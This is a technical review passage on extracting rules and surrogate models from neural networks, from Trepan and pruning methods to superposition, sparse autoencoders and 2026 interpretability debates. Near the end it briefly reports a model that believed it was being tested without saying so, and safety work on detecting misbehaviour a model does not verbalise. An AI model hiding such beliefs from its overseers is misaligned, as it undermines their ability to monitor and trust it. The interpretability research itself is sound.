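In their data-mining article, Craven and Shavlik compare the networks, the trees Trepan extracted from them, and the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data. Tree size here is the number of feature references. The fidelity figures come from Craven's thesis.

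| Problem | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Trepan tree size | C4.5 tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 26.3 | 35.0 |
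| Exchange rate | 61.6% | 60.6% | 54.6% | about 80% | 14.0 | 53.0 |

For the telephone-fault problem, Trepan described groups of 20 networks that make each prediction jointly. The exchange-rate problem was to predict whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark the next day. The C4.5 result on that problem comes from a run with only the 20 features that the network used, because C4.5 was more accurate with those than with all 69.

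Trepan's trees are more accurate than C4.5's on all five problems. The difference is statistically significant for protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults, but not for promoters or the exchange rate. Craven and Shavlik chose these problems because networks beat C4.5 on them, so the results show how much of a network's advantage a tree can keep. The tree keeps 8.6 of the network's 9.9 percentage points over C4.5 for heart disease, but only 2.4 of 5.6 for promoters.

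The promoter tree also has 15 times as many feature references as C4.5's tree. Craven and Shavlik describe the tree sizes in general as "roughly comparable", which is fair for some problems but not for this one.

Craven also tested whether m-of-n tests alone could explain the gains by running an improved version of ID2-of-3, which learns trees with such tests directly from the data. Trepan's trees were significantly more accurate on the same three problems. But the directly learned trees were more accurate at predicting the stress of letters in English words, with 85.3% against 83.9%. Craven attributes this to the size limit on Trepan's trees, since their fidelity on this problem was still rising as they grew.

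On the exchange-rate problem, the tree's fidelity to the network reached about 80% after the first test and then barely improved. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so a slight error could turn a predicted rise into a fall. Trading on the tree's predictions would still have earned about as much as trading on the network's. Craven found a similar pattern in a network that other researchers had trained to control lifts. A tree with only four tests chose the same action as the network, stop or continue, in about 90% of situations. Most disagreements came where the network's ratings of the two actions were almost equal.

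Trepan's invented cases are a weaker point, because a method that learns only from a network's answers depends heavily on which inputs it tries. The invented cases improved fidelity on heart disease, promoters and word stress, but on telephone faults Trepan did considerably better without them. The features in that problem depend on one another in known ways, and Trepan's simple model of the data ignores most such dependencies, so it produced misleading combinations.

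### What the network computes, and how

A Trepan tree describes which inputs lead to which class, but not how the network gets from one to the other. Two networks with completely different hidden units could produce the same tree, as long as they classify cases alike. This hardly matters to someone who wants to predict the network's decisions or learn about the data, but someone who wants to know whether and where a network has formed a particular concept needs a different kind of description.

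Craven distinguished "how" a network represents what it has learned from "what" it has learned. He pointed out that Trepan could also describe a single unit, or the conditions under which every unit in a chosen group has a high activation. The tree would then predict the activation of that unit or group instead of the network's final answer. The unit need not behave like a threshold unit, but the user must still divide its activations into classes such as high and low. This approach also does not identify which units or groups are worth describing.

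He also conceded that a local method might give better results for networks built from rules, if their hidden units still correspond to meaningful rules after training, and he suggested a hybrid of the two approaches. Another suggestion was to look inside the network for derived features that Trepan could use in its tests. Without them, the tree can test only the original inputs. That works well when the inputs are cholesterol levels or votes in Congress, but a tree that tests single pixels would be hard to understand, however faithful it was to the network.

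*J-Miner* (2026) extracts a small number of on-off variables from the internal activations of language models trained to classify text. It then finds one shared rule that predicts the classification from those variables. Its rules are compact, but the variables still need interpreting, as they do with the local methods.

### Surrogates today

Researchers now usually use the term "surrogate" for a simple model that imitates a complex one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists Trepan among the early examples and suggests replacing step-by-step tree growing with solvers that search for the best possible tree of a given size, using the complex model's answers as labels. This could improve on Trepan's choice of tests, but there would still be a trade-off between fidelity and size.

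*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses that compromise as minimising the sum of the surrogate's error and a penalty for its complexity. It also warns that one surrogate for all inputs can smooth over regions where the original model behaves differently. For example, a surrogate with an average fidelity of 95% could still be wrong on nearly every case in a small group.

One response is to explain only a small neighbourhood of inputs at a time, as the widely used method LIME does. Deeper networks are harder to imitate even within such a neighbourhood. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares simple surrogate models for networks of increasing depth. Linear surrogates lost fit most steeply, and ordinary decision trees levelled off or got worse once the network had two or three layers. Trees with gradual splits continued to fit well, but they send a case partly down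 both branches at each split, which makes the path to a decision harder to follow.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity but lose the advantage over simpler models that made the network worth explaining. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found such surrogates for networks that predict numbers, and some of them predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Craven reported accuracy alongside fidelity, which guards against overlooking this loss, and his promoter results show a milder form of it.

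Trepan's basic idea is still used with much larger models. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) builds a readable tree from the answers of a supervising language model. The rules start out short, and whenever the language model's answer contradicts one, the method splits that rule on a feature that distinguishes the conflicting cases. A rule takes effect only after the language model's answers have confirmed it in more than one episode. All other cases still go to the language model, so the tree only has to imitate the part of the model's behavior that it has learned reliably.

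Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) return to exact descriptions in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, converting a whole network into a tree that gives identical outputs. Their method, RENTT, works because a ReLU network is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are active. The tree's tests determine which region an input falls in, and each leaf contains the linear formula for that region. The conversion is exact for networks whose transfer functions consist of straight segments, and approximate for sigmoids.

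Such an exact tree is hard to read because each test is a weighted sum of many features, much like the net input of a hidden unit, and the tree can become very large. Monke and colleagues accept that people may not be able to understand the trees directly, so they use them to calculate how much each input feature contributes to the network's output. They still expect scaling problems with more complex networks and data, such as images.

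## The case for training networks that fit the assumptions

Craven and Thrun took the trained network as given and looked for a description to fit it. Other researchers in the 1990s first chose the kind of rule they wanted, then changed the training so that the finished network would suit such rules. On this view, if ordinary training doesn't produce on-off units and clustered weights, the training should change. KBANN partly follows this approach by starting from rules, but most of the methods below start from random weights.

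### Pushing activations to their extremes

The most direct change is to make the logistic curve steeper, as Shavlik suggested for the last stages of training. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) recommends multiplying every net input by more than 100 throughout training. The paper's method, HERETIC, then learns a decision tree for each unit and combines the trees into rules.

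Making the activation function steeper does not by itself guarantee activations near 0 or 1, though. Shrinking all the weights and biases to a hundredth of their size would exactly cancel a hundredfold increase in steepness and leave the same graded activations. A more reliable method is to add a penalty to the error that training minimises. Ishikawa's penalty, which Duch describes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, is the smaller of h and 1 − h for each hidden unit, where h is the unit's activation. The penalty is zero when h is 0 or 1 and highest when h is 0.5. Duch considers the method good but notes that finding a suitable initial network takes many experiments.

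In *GDS*, Blasig penalises the weights and biases instead. His hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve like the logistic function but with a range of −1 to 1. He wants every weight to be −6, 0 or 6 and every bias to be an odd multiple of 3. If the incoming activations are all 1 or −1, the weighted inputs then add up to a multiple of 6, and the bias moves the total to an odd multiple of 3. The net input is therefore always at least 3 away from zero, which puts the activation within 0.005 of 1 or −1.

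For example, a unit with two weights of 6 can produce either of two rules, depending on its bias. Its weighted inputs add up to 12 if both inputs are on, 0 if only one is, and −12 if neither is. With a bias of −3, the net input is positive only when both inputs are on, so the unit represents "and". With a bias of 3, it is positive when at least one input is on, so the unit represents "or".

Blasig uses a cutoff, initially 1.5, to decide which weights the penalty pushes towards 0 and which towards 6. For a weight whose size is below the cutoff, the penalty is that size, so the weight shrinks towards 0. For a larger weight, the penalty is the distance between its size and 6, so the weight moves towards 6 (or −6, if it is negative). The cutoff falls slowly during training, and by the time it is low, most of the unnecessary weights have already shrunk. The penalty as a whole starts at zero and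 increases only while the classification error stays below a chosen level, which gives the network time to learn the task first.

Blasig tried this on the splice-junction problem, using a network with 240 inputs, 20 hidden units and about 5,000 adjustable parameters. Only 61 weights and three hidden units remained after training. One of these units is on when at least three of four particular nucleotides appear just to the right of the position in question. The rules for the two kinds of junction each combine two of the three units. The restrictions did not reduce overall accuracy on this problem. The error on test examples was 6.75%, compared with 6.77% for ordinary backpropagation and 10.56% for the decision-tree method ID3.

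### Steering weights towards rules

McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, go further and repeatedly replace the learned weights with ones that correspond exactly to rules. Their network, RuleNet, learns to rewrite strings of four letters. A typical rule applies when certain positions contain letters of certain categories, and it rearranges the string. One rule turns "hedk" into "kheh" by moving the fourth letter to the front, writing an h, and then copying the second and first letters. The network has to discover both the rules and the categories.

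Each type of rule has a weight template, a pattern of weights with a few adjustable numbers. In the template for "both conditions hold", two weights have the same value, the others are zero, and the bias is −1.5 times that value. For "at least one condition holds", the bias is −0.5 times that value. Training starts with a single rule and runs for 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples. The method then finds the template closest to the learned weights, puts the template's weights into the network, adds room for another rule and resumes training. It stops when the rules cover all the training examples.

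On four sets of strings, RuleNet learned from about 5% of the possible examples and then rewrote all the test strings correctly. Ordinary three-layer networks also learned the training examples perfectly, but got only 7% to 35% of the test strings right. The comparison heavily favours RuleNet, since McMillan and colleagues generated the strings with exactly the kind of rule it can represent. Still, in this case a restriction meant to make the network readable also made it much better at its task. McMillan and colleagues also tried RuleNet on English sentences, where it had to work out the roles of phrases, such as whether "with the fork" names an instrument. Six rules gave the correct roles for 84% of 1,307 test sentences.

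Soft weight-sharing is gentler because it does not fix the target values in advance. Nowlan and Hinton devised it in 1992 to improve accuracy, and Craven used it in MofN-sws to produce the tight clusters of weights that MofN needs. Training minimises the cost

C = λE − Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ)

E is the usual error on the training examples, and λ sets how much that error counts. The second term measures how well a few bell curves fit the weights. In it, pⱼ(wᵢ) is the height of curve j at weight wᵢ, and πⱼ is that curve's share of the total. A weight adds little to this term if it is near the centre of a tall, narrow curve, and a lot if it is far from every centre.

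Each curve pulls a weight towards its centre with a force of

rⱼ(wᵢ) × (μⱼ − wᵢ) / σⱼ²

where μⱼ is the centre, σⱼ the width, and rⱼ(wᵢ) the probability that the weight belongs to that curve. A weight of 3.8 that clearly belongs to a curve centred on 4 feels a pull of 0.2 if the curve's width is 1, and 0.8 if it is 0.5. The centres, widths and shares change during training too, so the clusters form wherever the task allows. Craven gives every hidden and output unit five curves of its own, because MofN clusters the weights of one unit at a time.

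The extracted rules were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than rules that C4.5 learned directly from the data. For stress in English words, the networks were 87.0% accurate, the MofN-sws rules 83.0% and C4.5's rules 79.9%. For promoters, the figures were 92.1%, 88.9% and 86.5%. But soft weight-sharing made little difference to accuracy. When Craven applied MofN to networks trained without it, the word-stress rules were 83.1% accurate and the promoter results hardly changed. Soft weight-sharing did make the word-stress rules shorter.

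### Removing connections

Another way to make units readable is to leave them with very few inputs. *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (Setiono and Liu, 1995) reported that rules from such networks were comparable with decision trees in accuracy and size. *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 2017; first presented in 1995) describes the procedure in detail.

They first train a network with a penalty that shrinks small weights towards zero and keeps large ones from growing too much. Then they remove connections, using a limit derived from the slopes of the transfer functions. Suppose an input feeds a hidden unit through a weight w, and the hidden unit feeds an output through a weight v. Removing the first connection changes the hidden unit's activation by at most |w|, because the slope of the hyperbolic tangent is at most 1. The output's net input then changes by at most |vw|,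 and its activation by at most a quarter of that, because the slope of the logistic function is at most ¼. If every output is within 0.35 of its target of 0 or 1, a change of 0.1 still leaves it on the correct side of 0.5, so any connection with |vw| at most 0.4 is safe to remove.

This guarantee applies to removing one connection at a time, but the method removes every connection below the limit at once, so the network needs retraining after each round. If no connection qualifies, the method removes the one with the smallest product anyway. Pruning continues until accuracy falls below a level the user chose.

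The next step relaxes the on-off assumption. Lu and colleagues group each hidden unit's activations into clusters and replace every activation with its cluster's average. If the network becomes too inaccurate, they use narrower clusters. A unit can therefore have three or more levels, and the rules specify which level it takes. Craven describes a version that retrains the network after clustering.

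Their main example is an artificial problem in which age and salary determine whether a person belongs to Group A. The original network had 386 connections by their count, although the layout they describe comes to 356. Pruning left 17 connections and three hidden units. One unit had two activation levels and the other two had three each. One of these levels was 0.24, which an on-off description could not have expressed. The three units had 18 possible combinations of levels, few enough to check by hand. The resulting four rules matched the true definition of Group A exactly, while C4.5's rule generator produced 18 rules for the same problem.

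On harder problems, pruning removed distinctions that mattered. In one problem, a 50-year-old with the highest education level and a salary of 110,000 belongs to Group A, but none of the five extracted rules covers this person. The pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three of eight problems, tied on one, and were 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points worse on the other four. Lu and colleagues set the minimum accuracy at 90% and note that the networks were more accurate before pruning.

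Some hidden units still have too many inputs after pruning. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, treats each activation level of such a unit as the output of a new, smaller network, which he trains and prunes. He repeats this until every hidden unit has few inputs.

These methods were for networks with one hidden layer. González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, tested similar preparations on deeper networks. She trained networks on logical functions she had chosen, so she could check whether extraction recovered them. One preparation removes connections one by one, retrains the network after each removal, and restores the connection if accuracy does not recover. It spreads the removals evenly, so no unit keeps connections to most of the units in a neighbouring layer. Another preparation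 pushes activations towards their extremes.

Removing connections and pushing the activations apart each made extraction significantly easier. With both, very few thresholds per unit were enough to explain the unit's main behavior. González also found that she could reduce activations to discrete levels without a significant loss of accuracy. However, the functions were small enough to list every combination of inputs, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained on images or text.

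González's discussion of the parity function, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true, shows that a network's connections affect whether local rules can capture the steps it uses. Other researchers had built a parity network for eight inputs by hand, with at most two connections into and out of each unit, and a method called DeepRED recovered its intermediate steps exactly. In preliminary experiments, González trained fully connected networks with the same layers. These also computed parity, but local rules did not capture their steps. The rules for the first hidden layer involved most of the inputs, and when she extracted rules from only some of the possible cases, they were never more than 50% accurate on the rest.

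In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They searched for the smallest part of each model that could still do a given task, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary transformers with similar prediction error. In the quotation-mark task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single ones.

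Training sparse language models to fit the assumptions takes much more additional computation than it did for the small networks of the 1990s. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. They also had difficulty keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

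### Units that are rules by construction

Some networks need no search for rules because every hidden unit is already a rule. In RULEX, a method by Andrews and Geva, the hidden units are "local bumps" that respond only within a limited region of the inputs. Each bump consists of pairs of sigmoids, one pair for each input. Subtracting a sigmoid that rises at 40 from one that rises at 20 gives a ridge that is high only between 20 and 40. A unit is active only where all its ridges are high, so it translates directly into a rule such as "if age is between 20 and 40 and salary is between 50,000 and 100,000, then Group A". Duch notes that training keeps some of the weights fixed and that the method handles both continuous and discrete inputs.

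The rules are readable because each region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. As with Thrun's robot arm, a slanted or curved boundary needs many boxes.

Logic-gate networks are a more recent example. Each unit takes two inputs and computes one of the 16 possible logical functions of them, such as "and" or "exactly one of the two". During training, the unit computes a weighted mixture of all 16, with smooth formulas in place of the logic (a × b for "a and b"), so that backpropagation can adjust the weights. Afterwards, it keeps only the function with the largest weight. Felix Petersen and colleagues developed these networks mainly for speed. In a 2024 paper, they reached 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which good conventional networks exceed 95%. Every unit in their network satisfies the on-off assumption perfectly and has a rule with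 only two inputs, but there are 61 million units, and nothing in the training gives individual units a meaning that a person would recognise.

### The network left unexplained

Craven objects that special training changes what a network learns. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training examples equally well. If an ordinary network has the better bias for a problem, Craven says that researchers who train a special one have "dodged the issue", because the special network may be readable but the one people wanted to understand is still as opaque as before.

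This objection is decisive for someone who has to explain an existing network, such as one that a hospital already uses, even if the network trained to fit the assumptions is similarly accurate. Blasig's splice-junction network and the ordinary one had almost the same total error, but they made different mistakes. Blasig's had a lower error on one kind of junction (4.43% against 5.74%) and a higher error on sequences without a junction (6.71% against 5.29%). Given only their total errors, the two networks could disagree on as many as 13.5% of the cases, so rules that describe one perfectly could describe the other poorly.

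Someone who has not yet chosen a model can reply that a readable network is worth a small loss of accuracy. In Blasig's other experiment, networks predicted whether German interest rates would rise or fall over the next six months. His restricted network had an error of 25%, against about 20% for an ordinary network, but it had three hidden units and rules that an economist could check. The test set had only about 45 cases, so the difference amounts to roughly two predictions. Blasig accepts that such strong restrictions may hurt learning on some problems.

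The reply is weaker when a simpler method would work as well. On half of the problems in *NeuroRule*, the pruned networks were less accurate than C4.5. The rules extracted from them could still be shorter than C4.5's, but that is a separate benefit from keeping the network's accuracy.

Craven did not object to training simple models as such. Another chapter of his thesis presents BBP, which builds a small network without hidden units by adding one input at a time, each a single feature or a combination of two. Each addition concentrates on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. He argues that BBP's bias is closer than a decision tree's to that of a multilayer network, so it may suit the same problems as a multilayer network. He offers BBP as a separate way of learning from data and does not claim that it explains another network.

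A specially trained network could serve as an explanation of the original network if it learned from the original's answers instead of the true classes. It would then be a surrogate, like one of Trepan's trees, and researchers could measure its fidelity. Gao and colleagues went further and trained a sparse transformer alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. A change to a readable neuron in the sparse model then corresponds to a change inside the ordinary model, so researchers can test whether the explanation carries over. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

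## The case for groups of units as the terms of the rules

Another response is to leave the network as it is and still describe it part by part, but with groups of units as the parts. If a network stores its concepts as patterns over many units, those patterns would make better terms for the rules than single units such as h1 or h2. Near the end of their review, El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the right intermediate terms might represent "patterns of activity across groups of hidden units".

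The review doesn't develop the idea of using groups of units as the terms of rules, and for deep networks it recommends surrogates that ignore the hidden units. Tree-View, one of the methods it covers, comes close. It maps each example to a set of factors in the network's internal representation, then explains the decision with a tree that tests those factors instead of the inputs.

It is hard to know which patterns to use, and Trepan also left this choice to the user. A layer of 100 units contains about 10³⁰ possible groups. A pattern can also involve each unit to a different degree, so there are infinitely many possible patterns.

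### Three features in two units

The best-known account of such patterns is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. It treats each derived feature as a direction, meaning a fixed combination of values over the units of a layer. A layer has only as many perpendicular directions as it has units. If the directions may overlap, though, the layer can represent more features than it has units, and this is called superposition. (It is the reverse of the case that Weigend described, in which many units share a few features.)

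Suppose a layer has two hidden units and represents three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, it sets the two units' net inputs to the values below.

| Feature present | Net inputs | Activations of threshold units | Activations of logistic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.50 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1 | 0.38, 0.70 |
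| C | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0 | 0.38, 0.30 |

With threshold units, C leaves both off, as if no feature were present. Moving the thresholds doesn't help, because the first unit needs a threshold between 0 and 1 to distinguish A from no feature. That unit is then off for B, C and no feature, and a single threshold on the second unit cannot separate these three cases.

A network of logistic units can still detect C. If a later unit has a weight of −10 from each of these two units and a bias of 8.5, its net input is about 1.8 when C is present and below −1 in the other three cases. But no rule based only on whether the two units are on or off can identify C. Both assumptions behind local extraction fail here, because the information is in the graded activations and neither unit stands for C.

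Rules about directions work much better. To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies each net input by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. When only C is present, this gives 1 for C and −0.5 for A and B. If two features are present, their net inputs add up, so each of the two measures 0.5 and the missing one measures −1. A cutoff of 0.25 therefore identifies the features correctly except when all three are present. Their net inputs then cancel out, giving the same result as when no feature is present. Superposition suits features that rarely occur together, because such errors are then uncommon.

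In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, features formed regular arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The change between storing features this way and not doing so was abrupt. However, the paper also describes some layers as having a "privileged basis", which encourages features to line up with single units.

Not every distributed representation involves superposition. A 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* distinguishes it from composition, in which a layer might have one unit for "yellow" and another for "round" and represent a lemon by turning on both. Because each unit is readable, the ordinary rule "lemon if yellow and round" describes this distributed pattern, and the rules need new terms only for superposition.

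### Learning the directions

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to find the directions automatically. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and it tries to rebuild each set of activations x from a few of them:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + error

Here dⱼ is a direction and fⱼ is the activation of the learned feature that goes with it. The SAE calculates each fⱼ as a weighted sum of the numbers in x and usually replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts these weights and the directions to reduce the error, with a penalty for using many features at once.

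In the three-feature example, the ideal dictionary contains A, B and C. When only C is present, the weighted sums are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. The SAE replaces the negative values with zero, which leaves only C. C rebuilds the net inputs exactly, so a single term now represents a pattern over two units.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it tries to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. Like an SAE, it does this through a few learned features. It can therefore stand in for the layer, and its weights show which earlier features turn each learned feature on and how that feature affects the output. This resembles local extraction, with learned features in place of hidden units. But a transcoder can compute the right output in a different way from the layer it replaces. Anthropic studied this problem at small scale in "A Toy Model of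 Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness" (July 2025).

### Rules for attention features

Researchers have mostly interpreted learned features by reading the texts that activate them most strongly. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) consider this method subjective and often incomplete, and describe features with rules instead. They worked with GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

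GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. The hidden units are in the feed-forward layers (MLP layers in most papers), which process one token at a time. Attention layers alternate with these and have parts called heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Friedman and colleagues describe the heads, so their terms are patterns in the residual stream and in the heads' outputs, not strictly groups of hidden units.

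A head divides its attention among the current token and all the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. Two scores, both calculated from the model's weights, determine how input features affect an output feature:

- The **attention score** of a pair of features measures how much attention a token with the second feature attracts when the current token has the first.
- The **value score** of a feature measures how much it raises or lowers the output feature once its token receives attention.

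If both scores are high, the pair gives a skip-gram rule. For example, one output feature in the first layer is active when "If" appears somewhere before "then".

Other features need absence rules. One is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but not if "twitter" also appears. The value score of "://" is 0.119, while that of "twitter" is almost zero (−0.007). But "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), so it draws attention away from it.

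To estimate how large the effect could be, suppose all the activations are 5 and no other tokens receive attention. A token's share of attention is proportional to e raised to the power of its attention score times the activations of the two features. With "://" alone, the output feature has an activation of 5 × 0.119, or about 0.60. When "twitter" is also present, "://" receives 39% of the attention and the activation drops to about 0.21. A second "://" would raise it to about 0.32. Because the outcome depends on how often each token appears, Friedman and colleagues also define counting rules. They found a few examples, including a feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

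The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each, leaving 10,000 pairs. They then ranked the pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much the output feature would respond to a small change in the pair's attention score. With fewer pairs, the second method found more of the cases in which the output feature was active, but it also produced more false positives.

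The researchers trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of every head, using 2 billion tokens of web text. They then sampled 100 features per head and tested whether the rules could distinguish the passages that activated a feature most from random passages that did not activate it. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. In higher layers, the rules were less accurate and features needed more of them.

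Absence rules were common. Most features with a skip-gram rule also had a distractor like "twitter", and even in the first layer more than a quarter did. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. Adding one to four copies of a distractor to the start of matching passages lowered the feature's activation further with each copy. Someone who looked only at the passages that activate a feature most would probably miss such a rule, because those passages usually don't contain the distractor.

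This is good evidence that rules over learned features are possible in a real language model, though the test was fairly easy. Random passages seldom resemble the pattern in a rule, so an overly broad rule has few chances to fail, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that one feature at each token determines the attention between two tokens, but many pairs of features can raise or lower it.

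The rules also describe only part of the model. In the first layer, the conditions translate directly into words, but the output feature has no description of its own, so the reader learns when the feature is active but not what it stands for. In later layers, the conditions are learned features too, and the feed-forward layers in between have no rules. The number of rules is also a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so with 2,048 features per head and 100 rules per feature, its attention layers alone would need about 29 million rules.

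### Problems with learned features as terms

One objection is that the terms depend on choices made by the person who trains the SAE, especially the size of the dictionary. Suppose that A and B from the earlier example often occur together, which makes the net inputs 0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary with only A, B and C needs both A and B at an activation of 1 to rebuild these values. A larger dictionary can add a fourth direction, D = (0.5, 0.87), and rebuild them with D alone at an activation of 1. A penalty on the sum of the activations favours using D, because the sum is 1 instead of 2. For the same network, the smaller SAE would therefore lead to rules about "A and B", and the larger one to rules about the single feature D.

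The activations alone are not enough to determine which description is right, since (0.5, 0.87) could be two features or one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats the assumptions needed to identify the directions as a separate topic. Hidden units don't have this problem because everyone who studies the network finds the same units, though a unit may be hard to interpret.

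A second objection is that the error term, the part of the activations an SAE fails to reconstruct, affects the model's predictions. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Describing how features interact across layers requires several SAEs at once, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed in a reply that the drop in performance matters, but he found it hard to convert reliably into computing power and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

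Bushnaq's estimate is from 2024 and covers the SAEs of that time, but the point about fidelity is more general. Rules over learned features describe the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so even perfect rules miss whatever the SAE left out. Friedman and colleagues drop this error term from their analysis at the start.

Finally, learned features are graded too. An SAE feature can have any activation from zero upwards, and in the web-address example the size of the activations determines how attention is divided. The rules record only whether a feature is above zero. Friedman and colleagues concede that this "discards potentially meaningful information". Changing the terms from units to directions can therefore solve the problem of meaning without removing the assumption that each term is either on or off. The change still helps if a learned feature is usually either absent or clearly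 present, because a literal such as "C is present" then loses little information. This has to be checked for each feature, as it does for each hidden unit.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few interpretability tools worked with single hidden units by late 2026. Most used learned features or other directions, or had a second model describe activations in words. But several researchers had begun to question whether the field should have given up on units.

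The sharpest challenge came from Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, part of an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a pattern over the dog units, and that later units could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit does so, and knows of no other published circuit that shows a feature being stored and recovered this way.

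A pattern over units belongs in the rules only if something later in the network responds to it, as the unit with weights of −10 responded to C. Cammarata's argument removes one well-known example of superposition, but it is weaker as a case against superposition in general, because circuits take a lot of work to trace and researchers have traced few of them. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis.

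Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the essay with new measurements of single units in a language model. Tigges and colleagues object to learned features partly because using them requires transforming the model before studying it. They accept that some units have several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap's findings allow for groups of units without learned directions. They usually had to change many units before a language model got a fact wrong, so the fact is spread over a group. Yet the units in the group generally represent concepts related to the fact, which looks more like composition than superposition. If several of the units can make up for the loss of others, an m-of-n rule might describe the group well.

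The answer may also differ between parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the hidden units. One reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. Another is that overlapping features interfere with one another, so superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Linsefors limits the claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes a related distinction between storing features and computing new ones. If Linsefors is right, rules for a feed-forward layer could use learned directions in their conditions and conclusions, with single hidden units as the steps in between.

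Others have moved away from separate features altogether. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. A sentence can express things that no dictionary entry covers, and the method helped Anthropic find cases in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, a free-form description is harder to use as a literal, because a rule needs a condition that can be checked the same way every time. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, though the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

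Two of the largest interpretability teams have made complete descriptions of models a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make AI safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic. That team's main goal had long been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which is close to the aim of local rule extraction. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

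Lindsey cites the needs of current safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside, and researchers increasingly have to find out why a model misbehaved. Because these reasons are practical, the decision is weak evidence about whether units or directions make better terms for the rules.

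## How far a threshold can stand in for a sigmoid unit

Rules about hidden units and rules about learned features both simplify each term to on or off. For a logistic unit, the shape of the curve determines the resulting error, so one can calculate when an on-off rule is accurate enough to use.

### The gap at a single unit

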